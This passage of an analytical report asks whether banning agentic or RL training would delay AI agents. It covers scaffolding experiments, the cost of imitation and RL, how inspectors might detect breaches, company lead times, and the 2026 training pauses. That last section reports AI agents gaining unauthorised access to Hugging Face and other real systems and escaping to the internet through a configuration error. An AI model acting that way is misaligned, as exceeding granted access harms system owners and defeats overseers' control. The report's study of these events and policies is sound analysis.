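METR has tested that more directly by keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold. Its 2024 study started with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in a basic scaffold and made three improvements. METR first adopted OpenAI's chat format and built-in tool calling. It then added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and viewing images. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and let a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, choose among them.

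The success rate rose from 30% (±6 points) to 38% (±6 points), which isn't statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that dramatically improving an agent is hard once its model has been competently trained for agency, but it had tried only a limited set of techniques and expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

METR's last improvement would also be hard to classify under a ban on agentic training. The acting model's weights stay the same, but a second model, trained on ratings of an agent's work, chooses its actions. A regulator who counted this as scaffolding would be allowing some agentic training.

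In February 2026 METR published another comparison, of its own scaffolds with those that AI companies sell to programmers. METR's ReAct is one of the simplest possible scaffolds, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Its Triframe is more elaborate. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Anthropic's Claude Code runs a simple loop in which the main agent can start further copies to search through code or plan.

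METR measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. It then resampled the results many times to see how often the commercial scaffold had the longer time horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. When METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

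METR suggests, plausibly, that the commercial products didn't do better because its tasks have no user. People mostly use these products interactively, checking the agent's work as it proceeds. GPT-5 in Codex often finished a run with a short report offering to do more, though no user was there to accept. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to its to-do list after the plan had turned out badly. METR also notes that prompting the agents not to give up early might have improved the results moderately, and that a version of GPT-5 made for Codex might have used that scaffold better.

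These results are also relevant to another prediction Christiano made in 2023. He gave a 50% chance that dividing work among copies of a model, each seeing only part of the record, would help about as much as step-by-step reasoning. Claude Code, which can divide work this way, did about as well as ReAct, which can't.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (2026). They found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model, after accounting for the benchmark and the price of a run. Their data came from a public leaderboard that records the accuracy and cost of 18 models in different scaffolds, on benchmarks that include software, web browsing and scientific work. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold built for the benchmark reached the same accuracy as a general-purpose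 one for about a hundredth of the cost.

The effect of scaffolding also depended heavily on the model and the task. On a benchmark of scientific programming, one scaffold made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, switching to a research scaffold helped some models and hurt others. A model that beat another before the switch had only about a 58% chance of beating it afterward.

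Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of reaching a given accuracy, while METR gave its agents 8 or 16 million tokens per task and measured how long a task they could complete. Reaching the same accuracy for a hundredth of the price is valuable, but it doesn't show that a scaffold lets a model do tasks that were previously beyond it. The baselines also differed. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared specialised scaffolds with one general scaffold, in which the model has to write Python code for every action. They point out that the alternatives would have looked even better against a baseline without tools, and that the specialised scaffolds may fit their own benchmarks too closely to work well elsewhere.

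Claude Code did exceptionally well with Claude models on one of these benchmarks, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train its models with RL inside its own scaffold and adjust the scaffold to suit them. Their data can't show whether this explains the result. If it does, some of the apparent benefit of scaffolding comes from agentic training.

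### Memory on ARC-AGI-3

That connection is clearer on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, where an agent has to work out both the rules and the goal by playing. A level's score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $h$ is the number of actions in a human baseline and $a$ is the number the agent took. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%.

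ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model writes in its visible replies. Its Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and compacts the record when it gets long.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
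| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, come from different effort settings, but the gap between the scaffolds is about 36 points or more at every setting. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on games it solved in both. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that early press coverage compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had played in the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%.

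An earlier OpenAI experiment helps explain the gap. ARC Prize's harness had been discarding Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model kept having to work out the game again. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in explaining away a low score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the explanation.

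OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction. The Provider Adapter therefore lets Astra work as it did in training, while the Standard harness removes some of those conditions. The gap between them is a large effect of scaffolding, but it doesn't show that scaffolding can replace missing training. A model without agentic training would also benefit from remembering what it had tried. But it would have had no practice in building on its earlier reasoning over a long game, so there is little reason to expect it to gain as much.

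Scaffolds built by hand for these games had uneven effects. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, researchers designed scaffolds around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. One of these scaffolds raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize also released a scaffold that scores 100% on every public game by replaying a person's moves. In that extreme case the designer supplied all the skill, so the scaffold would be useless in a game that nobody had played.

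The paper also predicts that the best general ideas from scaffolds will end up inside models. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside technique for GPT-3 and was later built into o1 by OpenAI. Building it into o1 depended on RL, so a full RL ban would make such transfers harder and leave more of these ideas in the scaffold.

### Scaffolds that models write for themselves

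Developers may not have to design every scaffold by hand. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which a model attempts a set of tasks, studies the records of its successes and failures, and rewrites its own prompts, tools and memory. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Each model started with a scaffold whose only tool was a command line.

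Retrying tasks with the original scaffold worked better than rewriting it. One attempt with the original scaffold succeeded on an average of 67.6% of tasks across three models. Five independent attempts, with tests to identify a success, raised this to 82.0%. Five rounds of rewriting the scaffold solved 79.0% if a success in any round counted, but the best rewritten scaffold averaged only 69.7% per attempt. On 34 tasks that Wang and colleagues had kept out of the search, the rewritten scaffold and the original both scored 63.2%.

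The results on games were much better. Wang and colleagues let models write themselves notes, instructions and tools, such as one for comparing successive frames, while playing the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5%, compared with 43.3% when it made repeated attempts in a fixed scaffold with the same budget of actions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2%, compared with 21.1%, and on one game its score rose from 11.8% to 100%. On longer strategy and dungeon games from another benchmark, the improvement was only about 11%.

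Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that the models can solve, and that developers may have optimised the models for this benchmark during training. The games were unfamiliar and gave the models detailed feedback. Scaffolding may therefore be most useful where training has prepared a model least, which would help a developer trying to do without agentic training.

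But the models that wrote these tools were capable agents, and a model without agentic training might write worse ones. People could write the scaffolds instead, and so could existing trained agents if a restriction began now. Even then, a scaffold might not close the gap between models. With all its self-written tools, Terra still scored below the 44.3% that Opus 4.8 reached in the ordinary Claude Code scaffold.

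A comparison with RL would test more directly whether scaffolding can replace training. Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues claim in the title of their 2025 paper on GEPA, a method for automatically improving prompts, that it can outperform reinforcement learning. A better prompt could help more than a short round of RL on some tasks. To replace agentic training, though, the prompt would also have to keep a model reliable over hundreds of steps and work on tasks that weren't used in the search for that prompt. The Terminal-Bench results show that gains from such a search can disappear on new tasks.

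### Scaffolds around models without agentic training

Nearly all the recent measurements of how much scaffolding helps come from models that have already had agentic training, which could bias the results in either direction. Training may have taught the models to plan and check their work, leaving less for a scaffold to add. It may also have taught them to use tools and memory well, so that they gain more from a scaffold than a model without that training would.

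The older evidence on models without agentic training mostly concerns single answers. Researchers showed that including a few solved examples in the prompt could greatly improve the answers of GPT-3, a base model. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this technique improved performance on one set of language tasks as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training compute would, with smaller gains on others. These results show that a prompt can draw out a great deal of unused ability, but not that it can sustain a long series of actions.

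METR's GPT-4 study came closest to the right comparison for agents, but it tried the base model only in the basic scaffold.

| | Basic scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model | 5% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 after post-training (June 2023) | 30% | 38% |

If the better scaffold had added the same eight points to the base model, it would have scored 13%. If it had multiplied the odds of success by the same factor instead, the score would have been

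$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.38/0.62}{0.30/0.70}\approx 0.075,$$

which are odds equal to a success rate of 7%. Either score is far below the 30% that post-training gave in the basic scaffold. But the base model might have gained more, because a scaffold can fix simple faults that the post-trained model no longer had. It might also have gained less, because METR's better scaffolds relied on a chat format and a way of calling tools that OpenAI had trained the later versions to use.

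Looking at how models without much practice fail gives a better idea of what a scaffold could replace.

| Failure | What a scaffold can do | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Badly formatted commands | Reject them and ask again | Choosing a useful command |
| Invented tool output | Cut off the model's text after each command and insert the real output | Interpreting the output |
| Repeating an action that failed | Detect the repetition and ask for something else | Thinking of a better action |
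| Stopping too early | Run a test and send the model back to work | Judging when the work is done if there is no test |
| Losing track of the goal | Restate the goal at every step | Seeing what the goal requires in a new situation |

Scaffolds are good at enforcing rules that a programmer can write in advance. They help less with judgments that depend on the details of the task, such as which file probably contains the bug or whether a strange error matters.

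Golubev and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much each kind of failure matters. About a third of their agent's total gain came from imitating its own successful runs, and the rest came from multi-step RL. If the imitation mainly fixed badly formatted commands, and a scaffold could have done the same, then the scaffold would have replaced that third. This is only a guess, since imitation probably taught the model other things too, and a scaffold with better tools or repeated attempts could have recovered more of the gain. The estimate also comes from one model on one kind of task.

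Better base models might make scaffolds a better substitute for the missing training. Davidson and colleagues observe that many add-on techniques become effective only once a model is large enough, and that step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more. A scaffold that prompts the model for a plan is useful only if the model can write a good one. But a better base model would also succeed more often in its practice runs, giving RL more successful runs to reinforce, so agents with the training could improve just as quickly.

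## How cheaply could the missing training be added later?

A restriction on agentic training delays agents only while that training remains hard to add later. The worry about overhang depends on it being cheap to add. Published costs range from very low to very high because some are for copying an existing agent and others are for training one better than any that exists.

### Seventy-eight demonstrations

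In *LIMI* (2025), Xiao, Jiang and colleagues trained GLM-4.5, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on recordings of just 78 tasks. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 in a command-line program that gave it tools, continuing each task until it succeeded. Sixty tasks came from the everyday work of developers and researchers. GPT-5 wrote the other 18 based on pull requests (proposed changes to a software project). The recordings averaged 42,400 tokens, for a total of about 3.3 million, roughly the length of 25 long novels.

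The test was AgencyBench, a set of ten multi-part tasks such as building a chat program or comparing language models on a dataset. GLM-4.5's score rose from 45.1% to 73.5%, and the smaller GLM-4.5-Air's from 17.0% to 34.3%. When Xiao and colleagues instead trained GLM-4.5 on 10,000 examples from a public collection for coding agents, it scored only 47.8%. They conclude that autonomy comes from choosing demonstrations carefully rather than using a large number of them.

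But GLM-4.5 was already an agent. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that its developers added large numbers of synthetic agent recordings before post-training began. They then trained specialist models, including one for agentic tasks, first by imitation and then by RL. The final model learned from millions of examples that these specialists produced. It could repair 64.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified before it was trained on the 78 demonstrations, so the demonstrations may mostly have redirected skills it already had. A model under an agentic-training ban would have no such skills to redirect. The starting model clearly mattered, since GLM-4.5-Air scored lower with the demonstrations than GLM-4.5 did without them.

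The benchmark also favours LIMI. Its ten tasks are in the same two fields as the demonstrations, software and research, and the model used the same command-line program in training and testing. The paper's example of a user request is to build the board game Gomoku, which is also one of the ten test tasks. If that request was among the 78 used in training, the model had practised part of the test. On seven other tests, Xiao and colleagues report that GLM-4.5's average rose only from 42.1% to 45.6% with the program and from 48.7% to 50.0% without it.

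Training on two other public collections lowered GLM-4.5's AgencyBench score, to 29.2% after 260 examples from one and to 36.7% after 7,610 from the other. So LIMI is good evidence that a little training can greatly change how an existing agent performs in a particular setting, but weak evidence that it can create an agent.

### Copying an existing agent

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) is a better test because its experiments start from a base model, Qwen2.5-72B-Base. The researchers recorded about 74,000 runs in which an agent built on GLM-4.6, a later Zhipu model, attempted real software tasks. About a quarter of the runs passed the tests.

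They used the recordings in both mid-training and post-training. Mid-training comes between ordinary text prediction and post-training, and in it the model still predicts text, but the developer selects the text for a purpose. In mid-training they included both failed and successful runs. They also added millions of pull requests, each rearranged to give the problem, then the relevant files, then the edits in order. In post-training, the model imitated only the successful runs.

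| Training given to Qwen2.5-72B-Base | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Recorded runs in mid-training, no post-training | 47.1% |
| Recorded runs and Python pull requests in mid-training, no post-training | 54.8% |
| Imitation of successful runs in post-training, no mid-training | 56.6% |
| Recorded runs and all pull requests in mid-training, then imitation | 58.5% |

None of these models had any RL. Golubev and colleagues reached 39.0% with multi-step RL on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The size of the gap isn't reliable, because the scaffolds and training tasks differed and the *daVinci-Dev* researchers corrected a few faulty tests, but other teams' results point the same way. Of three agents built on Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, one trained only with RL scored 42.2%, and two trained only to imitate recordings scored 52.6% and 54.6%. *OffSeeker* (2026) makes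 a similar claim about agents that research questions online. Its agent has only 8 billion weights and learned entirely from stored data, including 33,000 recorded runs. On six benchmarks, it matched or beat systems trained with live RL.

Imitation is so efficient partly because a recording contains far more information than a score. If a run succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it passed gives

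$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information on average. This is one bit when half the runs succeed and only 0.08 bits when one in a hundred does. The recorded runs in *daVinci-Dev* averaged about 42,000 tokens, and the model could learn something from every word the agent had written. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that the move from text prediction to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Somebody has to pay for this inefficiency once, to produce the first good agent, but those who copy it don't.

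Developers also copy their own agents. DeepSeek used large-scale RL to train specialist models in six fields, including agentic programming and agentic search, and then trained one general model on their outputs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that models trained this way performed slightly worse than the specialists, and that further RL effectively removed the difference.

These savings depend on having a teacher model to imitate. In early 2023 there was no GLM-4.6 whose runs a developer could record, so the developer would have had to start with the few successful runs of its own model, as Golubev and colleagues did. It is also unclear whether imitation can make a model better than its teacher. The best *daVinci-Dev* model scored below the 64.2% that Zhipu reported for GLM-4.5, the teacher's predecessor, though the test setups again differed.

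### What a round of RL costs

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that turning DeepSeek's V3 base model into the reasoning model R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That is about 5% of the cost of training V3, which took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at the same price, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Most of the 147,000 chip-hours went to two training runs, one for an experimental model and one for R1 itself, which together took less than 12 days on 512 chips.

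Both figures leave out a good deal. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that outside estimates for V3 run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. R1's figure also omits preparatory experiments on a smaller model. More importantly for agents, the $294,000 of training greatly improved reasoning but added little agency. Almost all the written examples that DeepSeek used for R1 consisted of a single question and answer, and METR found that R1's time horizon was barely longer than V3's.

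*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a fuller account for Olmo 3, the open model family that Alparslan and colleagues used to study instrumental goals. Training the base model with 32 billion weights took 1.12 million chip-hours. Further training turned it into a reasoning model in 97,000 chip-hours, about 9% as much, or into an ordinary chatbot in only 7,000. The reasoning model needed more chip-hours than the chatbot because its practice attempts were very long, averaging over 10,000 tokens, and because its RL lasted longer. Practice at long agent tasks should need even more, since the runs are longer and the model has to wait for its tools.

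Experiments and failed attempts accounted for 91–93% of the computing that the Olmo team spent on RL, so the whole effort used 11 to 14 times as much as the successful runs alone. If DeepSeek's proportions were similar, R1 took $3 million to $4 million of computing in total. A latecomer with a published recipe can skip most of those experiments. If developers had withheld the training from the start, there would be no recipe, and whoever first broke the restriction would have to pay for the experiments too.

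Once a training recipe is known, even multi-step RL can require little data and hardware. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes training models to plan trips, in runs of up to 60 tool calls. The models first imitated 1,198 successful runs by a larger DeepSeek model, then practised on about 1,000 synthetic tasks. The largest model trained had 7 billion weights, and training it took two servers with eight chips each. A university laboratory could afford that, although the resulting agent is for one narrow kind of task.

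### Training agents at the frontier

A general agent needs practice at many kinds of work. For V3.2, DeepSeek built more than 1,800 environments and wrote 85,000 tasks for them. Each environment is a simulated workplace with tools and a way to score the result. DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on post-training as on pretraining. That is about twice R1's share, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same things.

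RL's share of the training budget will probably keep growing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula for how performance depends on pretraining and RL, and uses it to find the best split of a given budget. The larger the budget, the larger the share that should go to RL. For budgets larger than those tested, this is an extrapolation from the formula. If it holds, a ban would leave out a larger part of the ideal training with each generation of models, and the cost of adding it later would rise faster than the cost of base models.

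OpenAI's recent history suggests how much large-scale RL can achieve. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, and that post-training alone therefore produced 18 months of progress. If SemiAnalysis is right, post-training more than tripled the time horizon from o1 to GPT-5, in addition to whatever it had already contributed to o1.

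Environments are expensive, though nobody outside the companies knows how much they cost. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, cites a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's actual spending on environments for coding and computer use at tens of millions of dollars a year, growing three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still be less than $500 million. Neither figure is firm, because the first comes from budget discussions and the second from an investor in this market, who has reasons to expect growth.

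The Oxford researcher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that large-scale RL also gives poor returns. A reasoning model can improve through more RL or by writing more before it answers. Using benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much writing would take 10,000 times as much RL. A forum copy of the essay, *How well does RL scale*, extends the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much training compute, which other researchers equate to about 1,000 times as much writing. Matching one such step would therefore take about 1,000,000 times as much RL. Ord thinks RL grew so fast in recent years only because it started from a very low base.

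This seems to support a long delay, since the best agents would need RL on an enormous scale. But poor returns also make it easier to catch up most of the way. In Ord's estimate, the factor for RL is the square of the factor for writing:

$$R = W^2.$$

A latecomer with a hundredth of the leader's RL compute could therefore match the leader by having its model write ten times as much per task. The extra output would be expensive for a company with millions of users, but not for someone who wants a few capable agents.

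Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's estimate is based on little data and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. The estimate also comes from reasoning models, and RL may have different returns on tasks where the model must learn to use tools and recover from mistakes. The estimate is too uncertain to show how long catching up would take.

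A company that had already paid for a leading base model could probably afford to spend another 10% or even 50% on agentic training. But building environments and running experiments takes time. The company could do some of this work during a ban, because it needs realistic environments to test its models anyway, and it could use them for training as soon as the ban ended. The delay after a ban would therefore depend partly on whether the rules also covered preparation.

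### What each restriction leaves open

Each of the three restrictions leaves some of these cheaper methods available.

| Restriction | Substitutes still allowed | What an inspector would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step RL ban | RL on single answers, imitation of recorded agents, agent transcripts in pretraining data | Whether practice attempts are single answers or series of actions |
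| Full RL ban | Imitation of recorded agents, agent transcripts in pretraining data | Whether scores on the model's own attempts affect its training |
| Agentic-training ban | Ordinary written examples, and agent transcripts in pretraining data if the ban covers only post-training | What is in the training data at every stage |

A ban on multi-step RL would do little to stop a developer who can train on recordings of someone else's agent. It might not matter much whether the developer could still use single-answer RL. *daVinci-Dev* trained Kimi-Dev, which had already been through RL in a fixed workflow, to imitate the same successful runs. Kimi-Dev scored 56.2%, about the same as the base model that had only imitated them.

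A full RL ban would leave the same route open, and a regulator would have to decide whether the ban covers borderline methods. For example, OffSeeker's training included 21,000 pairs of responses, one better and one worse. An algorithm made the model more likely to produce the better response and less likely to produce the worse one, without new attempts by the model. Developers often use this method in place of RL from human feedback.

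The agentic-training ban is much stricter, but it has a gap if it applies only to post-training. The *daVinci-Dev* model that scored 47.1% had no post-training. It was trained on agent recordings during mid-training, when the algorithm was still predicting text. To close the gap, the ban would have to cover agent recordings at every stage, which would mean filtering them out of text collected from the internet.

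Pull requests are harder to classify. They record human work, but the researchers rearranged them to resemble an agent's workflow. They didn't produce a working agent without further training, so allowing them would probably weaken the ban less than allowing recordings of agents.

### Which breaches an inspector could detect

RL needs many chips, but most of them are only running the model, so an inspector who could see only a data centre's power use might mistake RL for an ordinary chatbot service. Morrison and colleagues found that generating practice attempts used 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to Olmo's reasoning model. They describe this work as functionally identical to serving a model to users on a large scale. The chips that updated the weights were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for attempts.

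One difference is that RL repeatedly sends updated weights back to the chips that generate the attempts. An inspector with access to the software or the internal network could look for these updates, but would also have to read some of the attempts to tell multi-step RL from single-answer RL. Purchases of environments would be a clue, but companies also use environments to test agents, and *daVinci-Dev* used them to make recordings.

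Imitation is much harder to detect. LIMI's entire dataset is 3.3 million tokens, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, so training on LIMI's data would hardly show up in a company's computing use. Some treaty proposals would cap the computing used for post-training, but a job this small would fall below almost any cap. Anyone with a copy of the weights could also do this training somewhere inspectors don't visit.

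An inspector could test the finished model instead. If a supposedly untrained model works smoothly as an agent and uses a particular scaffold's commands without being given them, it was probably trained on recordings of agents. But the developer may have included those recordings unknowingly in data from the internet, and better base models will be better agents even without them. A test could therefore justify a closer look at the training data but couldn't prove a breach.

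The agentic-training ban would therefore prevent the most if developers obeyed it, but it would be the hardest to verify. A full RL ban has a clearer boundary and covers larger training jobs, so inspectors with good access would have a better chance of enforcing it, though developers could still use imitation training.

### Simple agents and frontier agents

The delay would probably be short for simple agents wherever the weights of a capable model are available. A small team could start from an open model, collect several thousand recordings and train on them with a few servers. The computing might take days, and most of the remaining work would be choosing good recordings and testing the result. The worry about overhang is most convincing here, because few people would need to cooperate and an inspector would have little to look for.

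Training agents better than any that exist would take longer. Developers would have no existing agent to imitate, so they would need many environments, long practice runs and much trial and error. Only large organisations could do this at the frontier, and they would probably need months at least, even with a finished base model. A restriction could delay such agents considerably if it also stopped developers from preparing for when it ended.

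The boundary between these cases depends on when the restriction begins. Anything existing agents can do would remain fairly cheap to reproduce, so a ban that began in late 2026 would mainly delay abilities that no agent yet has.

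## Would developers hold back, and what happened when some did?

A small team can cheaply copy an existing agent, so the length of any delay depends heavily on whether one company, several companies or everyone gives up agentic training. One company holding back alone can delay agents only by about as long as its rivals need to catch up.

### When one developer holds back

Suppose company $i$ would have been the first to reach capability level $L$, but it gives up agentic training and everyone else carries on as before. The delay is then at most

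$$D_i(L) = \min_{j \neq i} t_j(L) - t_i(L),$$

where $t_i(L)$ is the date on which the company would have reached the level and $t_j(L)$ is the date on which another developer $j$ reaches it. This difference is the company's lead over its nearest rival.

Epoch AI tracks which model leads its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the new leaders held it for a median of about seven weeks. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, interprets this as a sign of much fiercer competition, though it also calls GPT-4 an outlier at launch.

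Seven weeks understates how far ahead a company can be, because a model also loses the top place when its own developer releases a better one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, and o1 led for another 98, so OpenAI held the top place for 194 days. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even within the margin of error, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only significant changes.

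Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar estimate in a November 2026 essay. He wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he considered a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race. The essay is quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of it.

If the leading company gave up agentic training today, it could probably delay agents by between a few weeks and six months. In 2023, OpenAI might have managed nearly a year, since no one else had a model as capable as GPT-4. These limits are rough because the index measures general capability, and a company's lead in agents could be longer or shorter.

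### When several hold back

If the leading American companies all stopped, the next most advanced developers would mostly be Chinese companies, many of which release open-weight models that anyone can download and train further. Epoch AI has measured in several ways how far they lag behind the American companies.

| Comparison | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight models behind best closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months |
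| Chinese models behind American models, since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Best open-weight model behind closed models in cyber capability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The cyber figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, may be a better guide to agents, because breaking into a computer system takes many steps and often requires recovering from failure. Developers may also tune open models to public benchmarks, which would make the general lag look shorter than it is.

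The delay could be longer than these lags, because some of the followers' pace comes from copying the leaders. If the leaders stopped, a follower could learn from recordings of the existing American agents for a while, but would then have to discover new abilities for itself.

Suppose the leaders stop, a follower is four months behind them, and progress is half as fast without a leader to copy. The follower would reach today's frontier in four months, then take 24 months to make the progress the leaders would have made in 12. A level of capability due in a year would therefore arrive after 28 months, a delay of 16 months rather than four. This example probably exaggerates how much followers depend on copying. DeepSeek built more than 1,800 training environments of its own for V3.2, so at least one follower can already do much of the leaders' work.

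### What a developer would give up

Recent revenue supports Gwern's argument that customers will prefer agents. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) credits coding and agentic tasks with lifting Anthropic's annualised revenue to more than $65 billion, or about $1.25 billion a week. A company that stopped agentic training could keep selling its existing agents, but it would gradually lose customers as other companies' agents improved.

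Those customers could switch to other models. Cloutier and colleagues judge that two recent Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same tasks. By contrast, they write that no one used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work when it appeared in January 2025. That is surely an exaggeration, but it fits METR's finding that R1 was hardly better than V3 as an agent. Customers seem to pay for a model's ability to act more than for its ability to reason alone, and a restriction would take away the ability to act.

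Developers also depend on agents for their own research. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents at OpenAI now handle some of the troubleshooting that support teams used to do, and that their success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. A company that gave up agentic training might therefore fall behind in building base models too.

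There is also evidence that agents are worth less than these figures suggest. A share of merged code measures only volume, and programmers may have directed and corrected much of that code. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that agents rarely did high-level planning. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, although they believed the tools had saved them time. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial shows that users' impressions can be unreliable.

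Disappointing agents probably give developers a reason to do more agentic training, as long as they expect it to work. A developer loses less by holding back when agents are disappointing, but customers who have to keep stepping in want a more reliable agent, and the obvious way to supply one is to train it more.

Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is for a company to promise restraint on its own. The company had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards. This argument serves Anthropic's commercial interests, but the lead figures give it some support, since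 a lone pause would gain little time.

### The pauses of 2026

Within six months of that change, OpenAI and Anthropic had nonetheless both stopped some of their RL. Although neither company meant to give up agents, these pauses are the closest thing to a real test of a restriction.

| Developer | What stopped | What resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on its latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks, and its largest planned RL run for longer | Smaller runs first, then the large run on 28 August |
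| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, for several weeks | Most RL, with some environments still paused at the end of August |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | RL and internal use, with internet access barred |

OpenAI's summer pause came after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test in July. OpenAI also had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might be capable of serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used the pause to secure its training environments and extend its monitoring. By 1 September it had restarted the large run but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

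Anthropic paused some AI training for similar reasons. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and another that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Anthropic also stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests of them, according to the news site OODA Loop. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

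The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the September halt began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said the halt lasted 11 days, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which puts the start on 20 September. However, KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Both dates could be right if OpenAI stopped some training first and extended the halt later.

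Other developers kept releasing models. On 21 August, Cloutier and colleagues called the previous two months a breakout period for open models. On 1 September, the day after Anthropic disclosed its pause, OpenAI said Astra would be available soon, and it released Astra that month. Rivals had little chance to match the summer pauses, because OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it had ended, and Anthropic had already resumed most of its RL when its pause became public.

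Anthropic later delayed a different stage of training, moving the start of text-prediction training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google claims the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google had presumably trained them before it knew of Anthropic's plans, so their release doesn't show that it refused to follow Anthropic.

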